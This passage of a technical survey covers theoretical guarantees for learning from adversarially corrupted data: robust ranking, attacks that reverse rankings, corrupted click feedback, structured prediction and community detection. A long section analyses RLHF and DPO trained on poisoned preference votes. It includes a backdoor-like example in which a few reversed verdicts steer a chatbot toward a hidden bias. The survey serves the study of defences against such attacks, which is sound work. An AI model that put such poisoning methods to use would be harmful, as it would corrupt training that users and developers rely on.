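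Suppose the loss is between 0 and 1 on clean pairs, and the rules that decide which of two items ranks higher have VC dimension d. With αn blocks, for some α above 2η, the excess risk is at most

8√2 · √(α/(α − 2η)) · √( (d(1 + ln n) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. As with their bound for single examples, however, δ must be tiny, with ln(1/δ) at least 4αn. The bound is therefore never below 64√η, whatever the choice of α. It is vacuous unless fewer than about one example in 4,000 is corrupt, and it goes to zero only if η does.

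For a loss that is bounded on every pair, the ERM bound is much better because its contamination term is of order η rather than √η. The median helps when outliers can have huge losses. Laforgue and colleagues saw the same difference in simulations, where outliers ruined the ordinary average for unbounded quantities but did less harm when each pair could contribute only 0 or 1, as in the AUC.

To estimate the AUC of a given scorer, they divide the positive and negative examples into blocks separately and combine every positive block with every negative one. If the corrupted shares of the two classes are η₊ and η₋, the method needs

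η₊ + η₋ − η₊η₋ < 1/2.

It can therefore tolerate up to 29% in each class, or 45% in one and 9% in the other. A simpler version uses each block only once. It requires η₊ + η₋ < 1/2 and discards most of the combinations, but its estimates are independent, which allows a stronger bound for bounded losses.

The learning algorithm adapts the gradient method of Lecué and colleagues, which computes each step on the block with the median loss. Under standard convexity assumptions, it converges to a scorer with the guarantee above. Laforgue and colleagues tested the approach on a related problem, learning a distance between iris flowers, with 10% outliers added to the training data. Ordinary gradient descent learned a poor distance, while the median version did about as well as training on clean data.

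Averaging over all pairs in a large block is slow, so a faster method averages over M randomly chosen pairs. The known error bound for this method shrank only like n^(−1/4) until Nong and Ledent (2026) improved it to n^(−1/2) in *On Finite-sample Concentration of Median of Incomplete U-Statistics*. At n = 10,000, that is 0.01 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants. They group the possible draws by how many distinct examples each contains, then apply a standard inequality to each group.

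Their theorem allows heavy tails but assumes clean data, and its blocks are too large for contaminated data. With 100,000 examples and a failure probability of 1%, a typical setting gives blocks of about 260 pairs. If 1% of the examples were corrupt, only about one block in 200 would contain no corrupt examples.

### How many outliers reverse a ranking?

In *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems*, Werner (2021) measures the robustness of a linear scorer by the smallest share of outliers that can reverse the sign of every non-zero coefficient. The usual breakdown point, the smallest share that can make the estimates arbitrarily large, is the wrong measure here because doubling all the coefficients leaves the ranking unchanged.

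Suppose there is one feature, length, and longer films get higher ratings. The adversary adds extremely long films with extremely low ratings, and gives the longest of them the lowest rating. Every pair that contains one of these films now favours ranking short films first. If the learner minimises the number of misordered pairs, the ranking flips once the clean pairs make up less than half of the total. This happens at

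η = 1 − √(1/2) ≈ 29.3%,

and Werner obtained the same limit for two labels.

With an unbounded convex loss, one outlier is enough to reverse a scorer with one feature, and p + 1 outliers are enough for a scorer with p features. For example, eleven outliers in a million training examples can reverse a scorer with ten features.

For several features and a bounded loss, Werner gives only upper limits on the contamination that can be tolerated. His attack needs a share p/(p + 1) of the data, where p is the number of features, or 91% for ten features. A simpler attack needs only slightly more than half. The adversary copies genuine examples and negates their labels, turning high ratings into low ones. A scorer and its reverse then do equally well overall on pairs of one genuine and one copied example. Pairs of two copies favour the reversed ranking, and they outnumber the pairs of two genuine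 examples.

Werner shows that when there are at least as many features as examples, an adversary cannot always reverse every coefficient. But reversing one influential coefficient may be enough to ruin a ranking, so this result does not make such scorers safe.

The top of a ranking is easier to attack. Werner also analysed a bounded loss that depends only on which items belong at the top and how the scorer orders them. With one feature, an adversary can reverse the ranking by making about 5% of the sample outliers if the top is defined as the best 10% of items. If the top is a fixed number of items, such as ten, the share needed goes to zero as the sample grows, because the adversary can corrupt those ten.

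### When noise is worse for some items than others

Even random labelling errors can stop a learner from finding the best ranking. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) studies labels that flip with a probability that depends on the item but is always below one half. A classifier with enough data and a rich enough model class still learns the right labels, because the flips don't change which label is more common for each item.

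The AUC depends on more than that. To maximise it, a scorer has to order items by their probability of a positive label. Suppose 90% of viewers like film A and 70% like film B. If 40% of the labels for A flip and none of those for B do, the share of positive labels for A becomes

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

B now appears better than A, and more data only makes the learner more certain of the wrong order.

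Menon and colleagues found conditions under which flipped labels don't change the order of the items. The flip rates must be highest for the items whose labels are most uncertain and fall as the labels become more predictable in either direction. The difference between the two labels' flip rates must also not increase with the item's score. Under these conditions, a scorer whose AUC approaches the best possible on the corrupted data also approaches the best possible on clean data. If both labels are equally common before and after the corruption, and the average of their flip rates never exceeds 30%, the excess ranking risk on clean data is at most 2.5 times that on corrupted data.

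These conditions are plausible for honest annotators, who make more mistakes on hard cases. A distributor who wants to lower a popular rival's ranking would violate them by corrupting the rival's labels, which are among the most predictable.

### Measures of a whole list

A common measure of search engine quality is the normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more weight to the top of each list. It divides each item's relevance by log₂(position + 1), adds up these values and divides the sum by the total for the best possible order. If only one item in a list is relevant, the NDCG is 1 when that item comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.5 when it comes third.

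The loss 1 − NDCG lies between 0 and 1, so the basic bound applies when each training example is a query with its whole list. If the adversary corrupts a fraction η of the queries, a learner that maximises the average training NDCG has excess loss at most 2η + 2Δ. The comparisons between pairs of items determine the order of a list, so if the rules for these comparisons have VC dimension d and each list has L items, Δ is of order √(d log(nL)/n) for n queries.

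Whether contamination is counted by item or by list matters here too. If each list has 100 items, an adversary who controls 1% of all items can put one false item in every list. Every training example is then corrupt, and the bound is vacuous.

Even for corrupted queries, the best constant for NDCG appears to be open, although randomised predictions reduce the 2η for classifiers. The bound requires exact maximisation, which is NP-hard even with linear scorers and lists of two items, because it then amounts to minimising the mistakes of a linear classifier. The bound does not cover the smooth surrogate losses that practitioners use instead.

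*Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 100 users who train ranking models on their own clicks and exchange the models directly. When 20 of the users sent malicious models and the honest users had no defence, the average NDCG of the honest users' top ten results fell from 0.42 to 0.09. The proposed defence gives an incoming model more weight the better it explains the user's own past clicks, which the attacker cannot alter. The NDCG bound does not apply to this attack, because the adversary corrupts the models and not the training data.

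### Learning from corrupted clicks

A site that learns from clicks also chooses what its users see. In the cascade model, the site shows a short list in each round. The user reads from the top, clicks the first attractive item and stops, so the site learns nothing about the items further down. Each of the m items has its own fixed probability of attracting a click.

Theorems for this setting bound the regret, which is the expected number of rounds with a click that the site loses over T rounds because it does not show the best list from the start. The corruption budget C is, in effect, the number of rounds in which the adversary falsifies clicks. Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, give an algorithm with regret of order

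mC + (m log T)/γ,

where γ is the smallest difference in click probability between an item that belongs in the best list and one that does not. The algorithm does not need to know C. It starts with versions tuned to C = 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and drops those that perform badly.

The second term is the best possible when there is no corruption. No lower bound is known specifically for corrupted cascades, but Ghaffari and colleagues argue that the regret must be at least of order C, which leaves a gap of a factor of m.

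To estimate an item's click probability, the algorithm divides its records into small groups and finds the share of groups in which clicks have a majority. It then calculates the click probability that would produce that share. For example, with groups of five, a share of 16% gives an estimate of about 0.3.

The analysis of this estimator mistakenly assumes a margin of error of order √(log T / s) after s records, even if a tenth of them are false. An adversary who falsifies a tenth of the records can make a click probability of 50% look like 60%, and no estimator can detect this from the records alone. The regret bound may still be correct. With a margin wider by C/s, the learner could rule out an inferior item after roughly C/γ extra records. Each of these adds about γ to the regret, so the increase is about C per item, or mC overall. Ghaffari and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm with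 a bound of the same form for the simpler problem of choosing one item at a time.

Ghaffari and colleagues simulated 40,000 rounds with about 500 restaurants, films or musical artists, and falsified the clicks in up to 25% of the rounds. Their algorithm had the lowest regret in most of the corrupted settings. The theorem does not explain this result, because at 5% corruption C is 2,000, so with 500 items mC is a million, 25 times the number of rounds. The paper also adapts an older method whose corruption term is the list length times C. With lists of ten, that term is 50 times smaller than mC, but the method did worse in the experiments.

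A regret bound counts the mistakes the site makes while it is still learning, which a generalisation bound does not. Picking the list from a random past round converts it into a generalisation bound, because that list's expected loss relative to the best list is the regret divided by T. The corruption term then becomes mC/T, which goes to zero if the number of false rounds C grows more slowly than T. If the adversary falsifies a constant share η of the rounds, the term stays at mη, which makes the bound vacuous for 500 items once η reaches 0.2%. The guarantee also covers only the m items in the catalogue, because the algorithm estimates a separate click probability for each item and does not use item features.

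## What is guaranteed when language models are trained on corrupted preferences?

Suppose the film site adds a chatbot that recommends films. The site shows users two answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and trains the chatbot on their votes. A distributor uses fake accounts to vote for whichever answer praises its films. The site's operators care how much genuine users like the answers the chatbot writes after training.

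Two common methods learn from such comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's probabilities directly. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) showed that, under linearity assumptions, the guarantees for both methods follow from the accuracy of a logistic regression.

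### From verdicts to a policy

Both methods assume the BTL model, with the reward r(s, a) of answer a to prompt s as the answer's score. A user then prefers a to b with probability

σ(r(s, a) − r(s, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

To cover new answers as well, the theory assumes the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, θ·φ(s, a). If x is the first answer's features minus the second's, the first answer is preferred with probability σ(θ·x). Estimating θ by maximum likelihood is then logistic regression.

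A policy gives a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. DPO considers the policy π* that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀, where β sets the size of the penalty. A short calculation gives

r(s, a) = β ln(π*(a|s) / π₀(a|s)) + a term that depends only on s.

The last term cancels when users compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore replace the rewards in the likelihood with these log-ratios and fit the policy directly. If the probability of each answer is proportional to exp(θ·φ(s, a)), fitting the policy is again logistic regression.

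### Three ways to measure the error

Suppose the site has 10,000 comparisons. In 20 of them one answer is in verse and the other in prose, and in the rest both are in prose. Users prefer prose in 15 of the 20, so the coefficient of verse is −ln 3, or −1.1. An adversary with η = 0.1% reverses ten of the verdicts for prose. Verse now wins 15 times out of 20, and its estimated coefficient is +1.1. Theorems in this area bound three different quantities:

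- The error in the reward parameters is 2.2.
- The error in predicted preferences is tiny. The predicted probability is wrong by 0.5 on 0.2% of comparisons, which averages 0.001.
- The loss in the value of the policy is large. A chatbot trained to maximise the estimated reward writes every answer in verse and loses 1.1 in reward each time. Genuine users would prefer a prose answer 75% of the time.

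As with a backdoor, a test on similar comparisons would barely register the attack, because so few of them involve verse.

### Coverage and pessimism

In a catalogue of films, the comparison graph determined which scores the learner could recover. When answers share features, recovery depends instead on coverage, which is how thoroughly the comparisons test each feature or combination of features. Uniform coverage means that the average of (v·x)² is at least some ξ > 0 for every direction v of length 1. In the example, this average is only 0.002 in the direction of verse.

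To see how coverage affects the rates, suppose a share p of the comparisons test a feature, and the adversary reverses a share η/p of their verdicts. If the verdicts were close to evenly split, the feature's coefficient moves by about 4η/p. The root-mean-square error over all comparisons is √p times that, or 4η/√p. This error is largest when the adversary attacks a feature with p close to η, where it is of order √η. So the parameter error is of order η/ξ, while the error in predicted preferences is of order √η however thin the coverage is.

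A learner can protect the policy by being pessimistic. It forms a confidence set of the values of θ that are plausible given the data and the possible corruption. It then rates each policy by its worst value over that set, relative to a reference policy. In the example, 10 of the 15 wins for verse could be false, so the coefficient could be as low as −1.1, and the pessimistic learner stays with prose.

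If users did like verse, the same learner would miss the chance to provide it. Its guarantee is therefore relative to a target policy that the data cover. The relative condition number κ measures this coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all directions in feature space, of the mean squared feature difference between the target's and the reference's answers to that in the training data. DPO has no confidence set, so its guarantee requires good coverage of every policy in the class. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard DPO cannot avoid this kind of requirement.

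### When the adversary can also change the answers

The first guarantees for RLHF under adversarial corruption appeared in 2024, and the paper has a revised version, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. Users compare two recorded sequences of H steps, such as two attempts at a game, and the adversary may change the sequences as well as the verdicts. The paper describes this as Huber contamination, but the adversary sees the data before choosing which ηn comparisons to alter, so it is nasty noise. The general method has three steps:

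1. Estimate the rewards robustly. The learner filters out extreme features, then alternates between selecting the share 1 − η of comparisons that the current θ explains best and refitting θ to them.
2. Form a confidence set of every θ whose average log-likelihood is within order ηH√d + (d/n) log n of the estimate's, ignoring smaller logarithms.
3. Find the policy with the best worst-case value over this set. For this the learner repeatedly calls an existing algorithm that learns policies from corrupted recordings when the rewards are known.

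With uniform coverage, the estimate of θ is accurate enough to use without a confidence set. The policy's loss is then of order η · exp(√log(1/η)), which is close to η for very small η. At η = 1%, this expression is about 0.085, hardly better than √η = 0.1. At η = 0.01%, it is about 0.002, compared with √η = 0.01.

If the data cover only the target policy, the loss rises to order η^(1/4). Finding the worst θ requires the slope of the best achievable value as θ changes, but the existing algorithm returns only the value, with an error of order √η. Estimating the slope from the values at two settings of θ a distance μ apart gives an error of order √η/μ from the values and another of order μ from the spacing. Setting μ = η^(1/4) balances the two. Mandal and colleagues also built an algorithm that returns the slope directly, by robustly estimating the average features of the best policy. This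 reduces the loss to order √η, but under a different coverage condition, and neither condition implies the other.

Zhou and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the original uniform-coverage proof reversed an inequality and so treated the largest possible curvature of the logistic loss as the smallest. The revised theorem includes the missing factor, which grows exponentially with the largest reward difference the model allows. Nearly all bounds for RLHF contain such a factor because rewards are hard to estimate when one answer almost always wins. Lowering an answer's win rate by one percentage point reduces the estimated reward difference by 0.9 if the answer wins 99.3% of the time, but by only 0.04 if the two answers are evenly matched.

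### Corrupted verdicts and privacy

Zhou and colleagues consider single answers instead of sequences, and an adversary that can change any ηn verdicts but not the answers. Ordinary maximum likelihood is then enough, without trimming. Omitting constants and the failure probability, the typical error in predicted reward differences is

(√η + √(d/n)) / γ,

and with uniform coverage the parameter error is

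(η + 1/√n) / (γξ).

Here γ is the smallest slope of σ over the permitted reward differences. The factor 1/γ is 4 when all the differences are near zero and about 150 when they can be as large as 5. The loss of a policy that maximises the estimated reward is at most twice the parameter error. The loss of a pessimistic policy is of order √(dκ) times the error in predicted reward differences.

The second bound is weaker than it looks because ξ cannot exceed 1/d when the feature differences have length at most 1. With 1,000 features and reward differences of at most 1, the bound's corruption term exceeds 1 unless η is below about 0.02%, even ignoring constants.

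The site may also want to keep individual verdicts private. In randomised response, each user's device flips the verdict with a known probability q before sending it, so nobody can be sure what the user chose. The learner replaces each received verdict z, which is 0 or 1, with c(z − q), where c = 1/(1 − 2q). The average of this value over the random flips equals the original verdict. At q = 0.4, c is 5 and the corrected values are −2 and 3.

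Corruption can change the corrected value more when it comes after the flip than before it. If a user lies and the device then flips verdicts as usual, the lie changes the average corrected value by 1. If an attacker forges the verdict after the flip, the corrected value changes from −2 to 3, a difference of 5. A user whose modified app skips the flip can cause the same change. Zhou and colleagues' corruption terms are therefore c times larger when corruption comes after the flip. The sampling terms grow by a factor of c in either case.

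The extra factor of c is probably unavoidable under uniform coverage. Random flips shrink the total variation distance between any two distributions of verdicts by a factor of c, so an adversary that acts after the flips can hide a difference c times as large. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a factor of √c is enough without uniform coverage. The calculation with a rarely tested feature is consistent with this, since the worst case becomes p ≈ cη, with an error of order √(cη).

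The same correction works when verdicts flip at random with a known probability. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan used it in a robust version of DPO in 2024 and proved that the loss is at most of order n^(−1/4). Zhou and colleagues improved this bound to n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reaching a loss of 0.01 takes 10,000 comparisons under the new bound and 100 million under the old one. If an adversary chooses which verdicts to change, the bound for this method has an additional term of order √η, which does not shrink as n grows.

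### Several agents with different preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to several agents, such as autonomous vehicles, each with its own rewards and its own preference between the runs in every recorded pair. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. The error is the total that the agents could gain from such deviations.

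With uniform coverage this error is again close to order η, but the bound has a factor of e^H for runs of H steps, which is about 22,000 at H = 10. Under a weaker condition, that the data cover one equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent, the error is of order √η. Covering the equilibrium alone is not enough, because the learner could not tell whether an agent would gain by deviating.

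Both methods take too long to run in general, so Nika and colleagues also give a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal. The algorithm's error is also of order √η.

### A few false votes in each round

A method that does not assume linear rewards comes from Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*. It proposes small changes to a trained language model and keeps a change if the new version wins a comparison with the best one so far. After b rounds, the data have influenced the model only through b such choices. Suppose each round uses n independent preferences and the adversary can alter k of them. The theorem bounds the probability that the adversary changes the final model by

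b(2k + 1) / √(2πn).

The adversary can change the outcome of a round only when the vote is within about k of a tie, which is unlikely for large n. The constant in the bound appears too small for an adversary that sees the votes. With one round of 101 votes from evenly divided users and k = 1, the adversary can reverse any 51 to 50 result. Such results occur 15.8% of the time, but the formula gives 11.9%. A larger constant would not change the order of the bound.

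Even as stated, the bound is vacuous for a typical experiment in the paper, with 150 rounds and 7,473 training problems, because it exceeds 1 at k = 1. Bringing it below 5% would take about 13 million preferences per round. If the adversary controls a constant share of the preferences, the bound gets worse as n grows. It also limits only how much the result changes, not how good the model is.

The paper's generalisation bound is more useful under corruption. If the random seed is fixed in advance and each round has two possible outcomes, b rounds can produce at most 2^b final models. For 150 rounds and 7,473 problems, with 99% confidence, every one of these models has a clean training accuracy within 0.086 of its true accuracy. The adversary can change the measured accuracy by at most η, so at η = 5% the final model's measured accuracy is within 0.136 of its true accuracy. The bound holds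 for language models of any size. The improvements are modest, however. With 150 rounds, accuracy on new maths problems rose from 80.0% to 82.9% for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 0.3 points for one with 8 billion.

### Comparing the rates

The table lists only the effect of corruption and omits constants and the factors for coverage and dimension. Every row except the last assumes linear rewards. The factor c applies when corruption comes after the random flips.

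| Setting | What the adversary may change | What the data must cover | Effect of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences, one agent | sequences and verdicts | every direction | loss close to η |
| Sequences, one agent | sequences and verdicts | the target policy (relative condition number) | loss η^(1/4) |
| Sequences, one agent | sequences and verdicts | the target policy (generalised coverage ratio) | loss √η |
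| Single answers, RLHF | verdicts | every direction | loss η, or cη |
| Single answers, pessimistic RLHF | verdicts | the target policy | loss √η, or c√η |
| Single answers, DPO | verdicts | every policy in the class | loss √η, or c√η |
| Several agents | runs and verdicts | every direction | total gain from deviating close to η |
| Several agents | runs and verdicts | one equilibrium and single-agent deviations | total gain from deviating √η |
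| Repeated comparison of models | k verdicts per round | no condition | chance of a different model of order bk/√n |

In reinforcement learning with observed rewards, the loss is known to be at least of order dη. Zhou and colleagues argue that this lower bound carries over to preferences, which contain less information than rewards. Under the best possible uniform coverage, ξ = 1/d, their upper bound matches it except for a factor of 1/γ. Under weaker coverage, the lower bound scales with η and the upper bound with √η, and Nika and colleagues also list closing this gap as an open question. The verse example does not settle the question, because for a fixed p the damage is proportional to η.

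### Assumptions and experiments

In practice, the reward model is usually a neural network that learns its features from the same comparisons, so the adversary can influence the features too. Nika and colleagues give two reasons why the theory is still limited to linear rewards. They know of no robust maximum-likelihood method for more general models, and the existing theory for nonlinear reinforcement learning defines corruption in terms of observed rewards, which preference data do not contain.

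The assumption that all honest users share one reward function also fails when tastes differ. If 30% of users have the opposite taste to the rest, the data look the same as if everyone agreed and an adversary had reversed 30% of the comparisons at random. A method that discards the comparisons that fit its model worst may discard the minority's honest ones.

Experiments have barely tested the predicted rates. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, on synthetic preferences about personal finance and compared its answers with those it gave before that training. With c ≈ 2.2, the trained model won 69.6% of comparisons when corruption came before the random flips and 65.4% when it came after, but the standard deviation across runs was about 5 points. With c ≈ 4.1, the figures were 64.4% and 58.6%, with standard deviations below 3 points. These results fit the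 prediction that corruption does more harm when it comes after the random flips. But η was 0.1 throughout and the corrupted verdicts were chosen at random, so the experiment tests neither the dependence on η nor the worst case.

Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world with linear rewards and leave language models to future work. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied η in a language model's preference data to test whether the loss is of order η or √η.

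## What is known for graphs, sequences and other structured outputs?

Structured prediction means predicting an object made of linked parts, such as a ranking, a label for every word in a sentence, a label for every pixel in an image, or a division of a network into communities.

Suppose the film site wants to find the film titles that reviewers mention. Annotators have labelled each word of the training reviews "title" or "other", and the learner must label the words of new reviews. The labels are linked because a word is more likely to be part of a title if the word before it is. One possible loss is the share of words with the wrong label. A stricter loss is 1 if any label in the review is wrong and 0 otherwise.

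Both losses lie between 0 and 1, so the basic bound for ERM applies when the adversary corrupts a share η of whole reviews. With each review counted as one example, the excess risk is at most 2η + 2Δ. The uniform deviation Δ depends on the number of reviews, not the number of words, because words in the same review are not independent.

### When the adversary corrupts parts

If every review has 50 words, an adversary who can change 2% of the labels can put one wrong label in each review. This corrupts every training example and makes the bound vacuous, just as one false item in every ranked list does.

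If the loss is the share of wrong labels, the proof of the basic bound works with η as the share of corrupted labels. Changing one of a review's 50 labels changes the loss on that review by at most 0.02, so the average losses on the clean and corrupted samples differ by at most the share of labels changed. If 2% of labels are corrupted, the contamination term is 0.04.

No such repair works for the stricter loss. Suppose every review contains the word "It" exactly once, and the learner doesn't know whether it is always a film title or always a pronoun. The adversary reverses the label of "It" in half of the reviews, which changes only 1% of all labels. The training data then look the same in both cases. A fixed rule gets every review wrong in one of the two cases, and a coin flip gets half of the reviews wrong. Under the first loss, a fixed rule's loss from the same attack is only 0.02, which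 is 2η.

But the first loss can be low even when the learner fails seriously. If titles make up 2% of the words and an adversary relabels them all "other", a learner that labels every word "other" has a loss of only 0.02 but never finds a title.

An adversary that can also change words can do more damage, because one word may determine many labels. Suppose each text has 50 words and starts with A or B, equally often. Under one rule, all the later words have label 1 after A and label 0 after B. Under another rule, these labels are reversed. The adversary swaps the first word in half of the texts that start with A and half of those that start with B, which changes 1% of all words. The two rules then produce the same training data, so the learner can only guess the other 49 labels.

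The damage is limited if each predicted label depends on at most w nearby words. A corrupted position then affects the loss at no more than w positions, and the same proof gives an excess risk of at most

2wη + 2Δ,

where η is the share of positions at which the adversary changes the word, the label or both. With w = 5 and η = 2%, the contamination term is 0.2.

A useful theory of part-level corruption therefore needs a loss that sums over the parts and a limit on how far one part's influence reaches. To protect rare labels, it also needs a separate limit on the corruption of each kind of part, much as bounds for pairwise comparisons need a limit for each item.

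Existing work covers some of these elements, but without an adversary. *Localized Structured Prediction* (2018) defines losses part by part for clean data. In speech recognition, for example, a stretch of audio corresponds to a stretch of text. *Improving Training on Noisy Stuctured Labels* (2020) models errors in individual labels, such as those of pixels. Each observed label depends randomly on the true label and on a relevant subset of the inputs and other observed labels, and the learner also has a small set of verified examples. No published bound seems to cover structured prediction when an adversary corrupts individual parts. Statisticians have studied tables in which scattered cells are corrupt, and some of their methods may carry over.

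### Estimating the distribution of whole objects

More is known about estimating the distribution of the objects when the adversary corrupts a share η of them. A good estimate also gives good predictions. If the estimate is within total variation distance τ of the true distribution, replacing the true distribution with it changes the expected loss of any rule by at most τ, so the best rule under the estimate has excess risk at most 2τ.

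The simplest method treats each possible object as a separate outcome and estimates its probability by its observed frequency. Bateni and Dalalyan proved that, when only s outcomes have non-zero probability, the best possible error depends on the distance used to measure it. The last column gives the number of corrupted objects at which the contamination term equals the sampling term, for s = 100 and a million objects, ignoring constants.

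| Distance | Best error, up to constants | Corrupted objects |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | √(s/n) + η | 10,000 |
| Euclidean | √(1/n) + η | 1,000 |
| Hellinger | √(s/n) + √η | 100 |

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities. If the adversary adds copies of an object that otherwise never occurs, the object's estimated probability rises from 0 to η, and its square root rises from 0 to √η.

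The observed frequencies achieve all three rates, even under nasty noise and without knowledge of s or η, because one false object changes each frequency by at most 1/n. But these frequencies ignore the links between parts. A review of 50 words has 2^50, or about 10^15, possible label sequences, so the sampling error is small only if few of them occur.

### Ising models

An Ising model describes an object by the links between pairs of its parts. Each part has a value x_i of 1 or −1. For example, an object could be one viewer's likes and dislikes for d films. Its probability is proportional to

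exp( Σ θ_ij x_i x_j + Σ θ_i x_i ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of parts. If θ_ij is positive, viewers who like film i tend to like film j. The second sum, called the external field, makes some films more popular than others.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Outlier-Robust Learning of Ising Models Under Dobrushin's Condition*, gave the first efficient algorithm for estimating these models under total variation contamination. Dobrushin's condition limits the dependence between parts. For every part i, the sum of |θ_ij| over the other parts must be below 1 by a fixed margin. If there is no external field and η is below a small constant, the total variation error is at most of order

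η log(1/η)

with probability 99%. This takes about d²/η² samples, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 films and η = 1%, that is 100 million viewers, and η log(1/η) is 0.046. No method can achieve an error below order η.

The algorithm estimates the average of x_i x_j for every pair of films, and these averages determine the model. Like Liu and Moitra's algorithm for the Mallows model, it starts with a rough filter, then alternates between improving its estimate of the averages and its estimate of the covariance. Weak dependence makes the rough start possible. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that under Dobrushin's condition the variance of any weighted sum of the products is within constant factors of the sum of the squared weights.

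Dobrushin's condition excludes many realistic label sequences. If each label in a long chain is linked only to its two neighbours, with equal strength and no external field, the condition requires each link strength θ to be below 1/2, so neighbouring labels agree less than 73.1% of the time. In the title-finding task, they agree much more often, since most words are not in titles. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a similar theorem for models with an external field, but only if the field and the links are both weak enough. The theorem guarantees that the estimated distribution is accurate, but not that the estimated parameters are.

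A learner can estimate the distribution accurately and still not know which parts are linked. With two films and θ₁₂ = 0.04, viewers give both films the same verdict 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. An adversary with η = 0.02 can remove this difference, so the learner cannot tell whether the link exists. If each value instead flips independently at random, algorithms can recover the links under suitable conditions.

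### Networks with corrupted members

In community detection, the learner receives a single network and labels every node in it. It is judged on those labels, so the task is neither to predict on new data nor to estimate a distribution.

Suppose the film site has N accounts with an average of g friends each, divided into k equal communities, such as horror fans and comedy fans. In the stochastic block model, two accounts become friends with probability

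(1 + (1 − 1/k)ρ) · g/N

if they are in the same community, and (1 − ρ/k) · g/N otherwise. The bias ρ is between 0 and 1. With two communities, g = 20 and ρ = 1, a member has on average 15 friends in the same community and 5 in the other.

Whether a learner can do better than chance depends on the Kesten-Stigum threshold, ρ²g > k². The example meets this condition, since 20 > 4. Below the threshold, no method beats chance by a fixed margin when there are two communities, and there is strong evidence that no fast method does when there are more.

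The adversary picks ηN accounts and rewrites all their friendships, which gives it a lot of power in a sparse network. A million accounts with 20 friends each have 10 million friendships, but connecting 1,000 of those accounts to everyone would add about a billion.

Researchers reached the threshold under corruption in several steps. *Robust recovery for stochastic block models* (2021) covers an adversary who alters a vanishing share of the edges. *Reaching Kesten-Stigum Threshold in the Stochastic Block Model under Node Corruptions* (2023) allows a constant share of corrupted nodes when there are two communities. The permitted share depends only on how far the network is above the threshold. *Robust recovery for stochastic block models, simplified and generalized* (2024) extends edge robustness to block models with any constant number of communities. According to that paper, any algorithm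 that withstands corrupted edges in sparse networks can be converted into one that withstands corrupted nodes.

These results guarantee only that the labels are better than chance. On clean data, the lowest achievable share of wrong labels is about exp(−C/k), where C = (√(Np) − √(Nq))² and p and q are the two friendship probabilities. In the example, this is about 7%. Doubling everyone's number of friends would reduce it to about 0.5%.

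In November 2025, Ding, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Rate-optimal community detection near the KS threshold via node-robust algorithms*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm whose expected error is at most

exp(−C/k + O(ρ√g)) + poly(k) · η,

where poly(k) is some fixed power of k. It requires ρ²g to be at least a constant times k² log k, which is above the threshold by only a factor of order log k. An earlier algorithm by Liu and Moitra required ρ²g to be of order k^102. With two communities, that is about 5 × 10^30 friends per account, ignoring constants. The new theorem is still asymptotic, because it assumes that k is at most N^0.001. Taken literally, this would require more than 10^301 accounts for two communities.

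The usual method on clean data finds a rough division and then moves each member to the community where most of their friends are. Fake accounts can distort both steps. Ding and colleagues instead look for labels consistent with polynomial inequalities that a genuine network satisfies. If a sufficiently simple algebraic proof, called a sum-of-squares proof, shows that all such labels are accurate, a standard optimisation method can find good labels in polynomial time. Their algorithm uses this to split the network in two, keeps splitting the parts until there are k groups, and then corrects the labels with a robust majority vote.

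The contamination term cannot vanish, because the friendships of a fake account contain no information about its true community. Ding and colleagues show that no method can keep the clean-data rate unless η is at most about exp(−C/k). They leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve this rate without the factor log k, which is unknown even for clean networks.

Liu and Moitra's algorithm also withstands an adversary who adds friendships within communities and removes friendships between them. Larsen and colleagues point out that these seemingly helpful changes can make the communities harder to recover. They took the term "monotone adversary" from this work for their own adversary, who adds correctly labelled examples.

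### Outputs with many labels

A learner can also treat each whole output as a single label from a very large set. If the set is finite, uniform convergence still holds for learnable classes, but the error bound includes a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of labels. For 2^50 label sequences, the natural logarithm is about 35.

Learning efficiently is harder. *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (2026) describes an earlier method for linear classifiers with several labels that tolerates label noise only at a rate of order ε, the target error, even when the inputs are normally distributed. With two labels, efficient methods tolerate a constant noise rate if the inputs have thin tails and stay away from the decision boundary. The 2026 paper extends this approach to any finite number of labels and to nasty noise.

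With infinitely many labels, uniform convergence can fail even when learning is easy. Suppose a censor has a secret list of banned films, and each possible list has its own serial number. Films on the censor's list are labelled with the list's serial number, and all others are labelled "clear". If 1,000 training films are all labelled "clear", ERM may choose the list of every other film in the catalogue. This fits the data perfectly but may be wrong on nearly every new film. A better learner predicts "clear" until it sees a serial number, which reveals the whole list. Its expected error after 1,000 examples is below 0.0004, whatever the list.

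Uniform convergence can also fail for partial classes, in which a hypothesis may be undefined on some inputs. For instance, a linear classifier may be undefined close to its boundary. In this setting, genuine examples never fall where the true rule is undefined.

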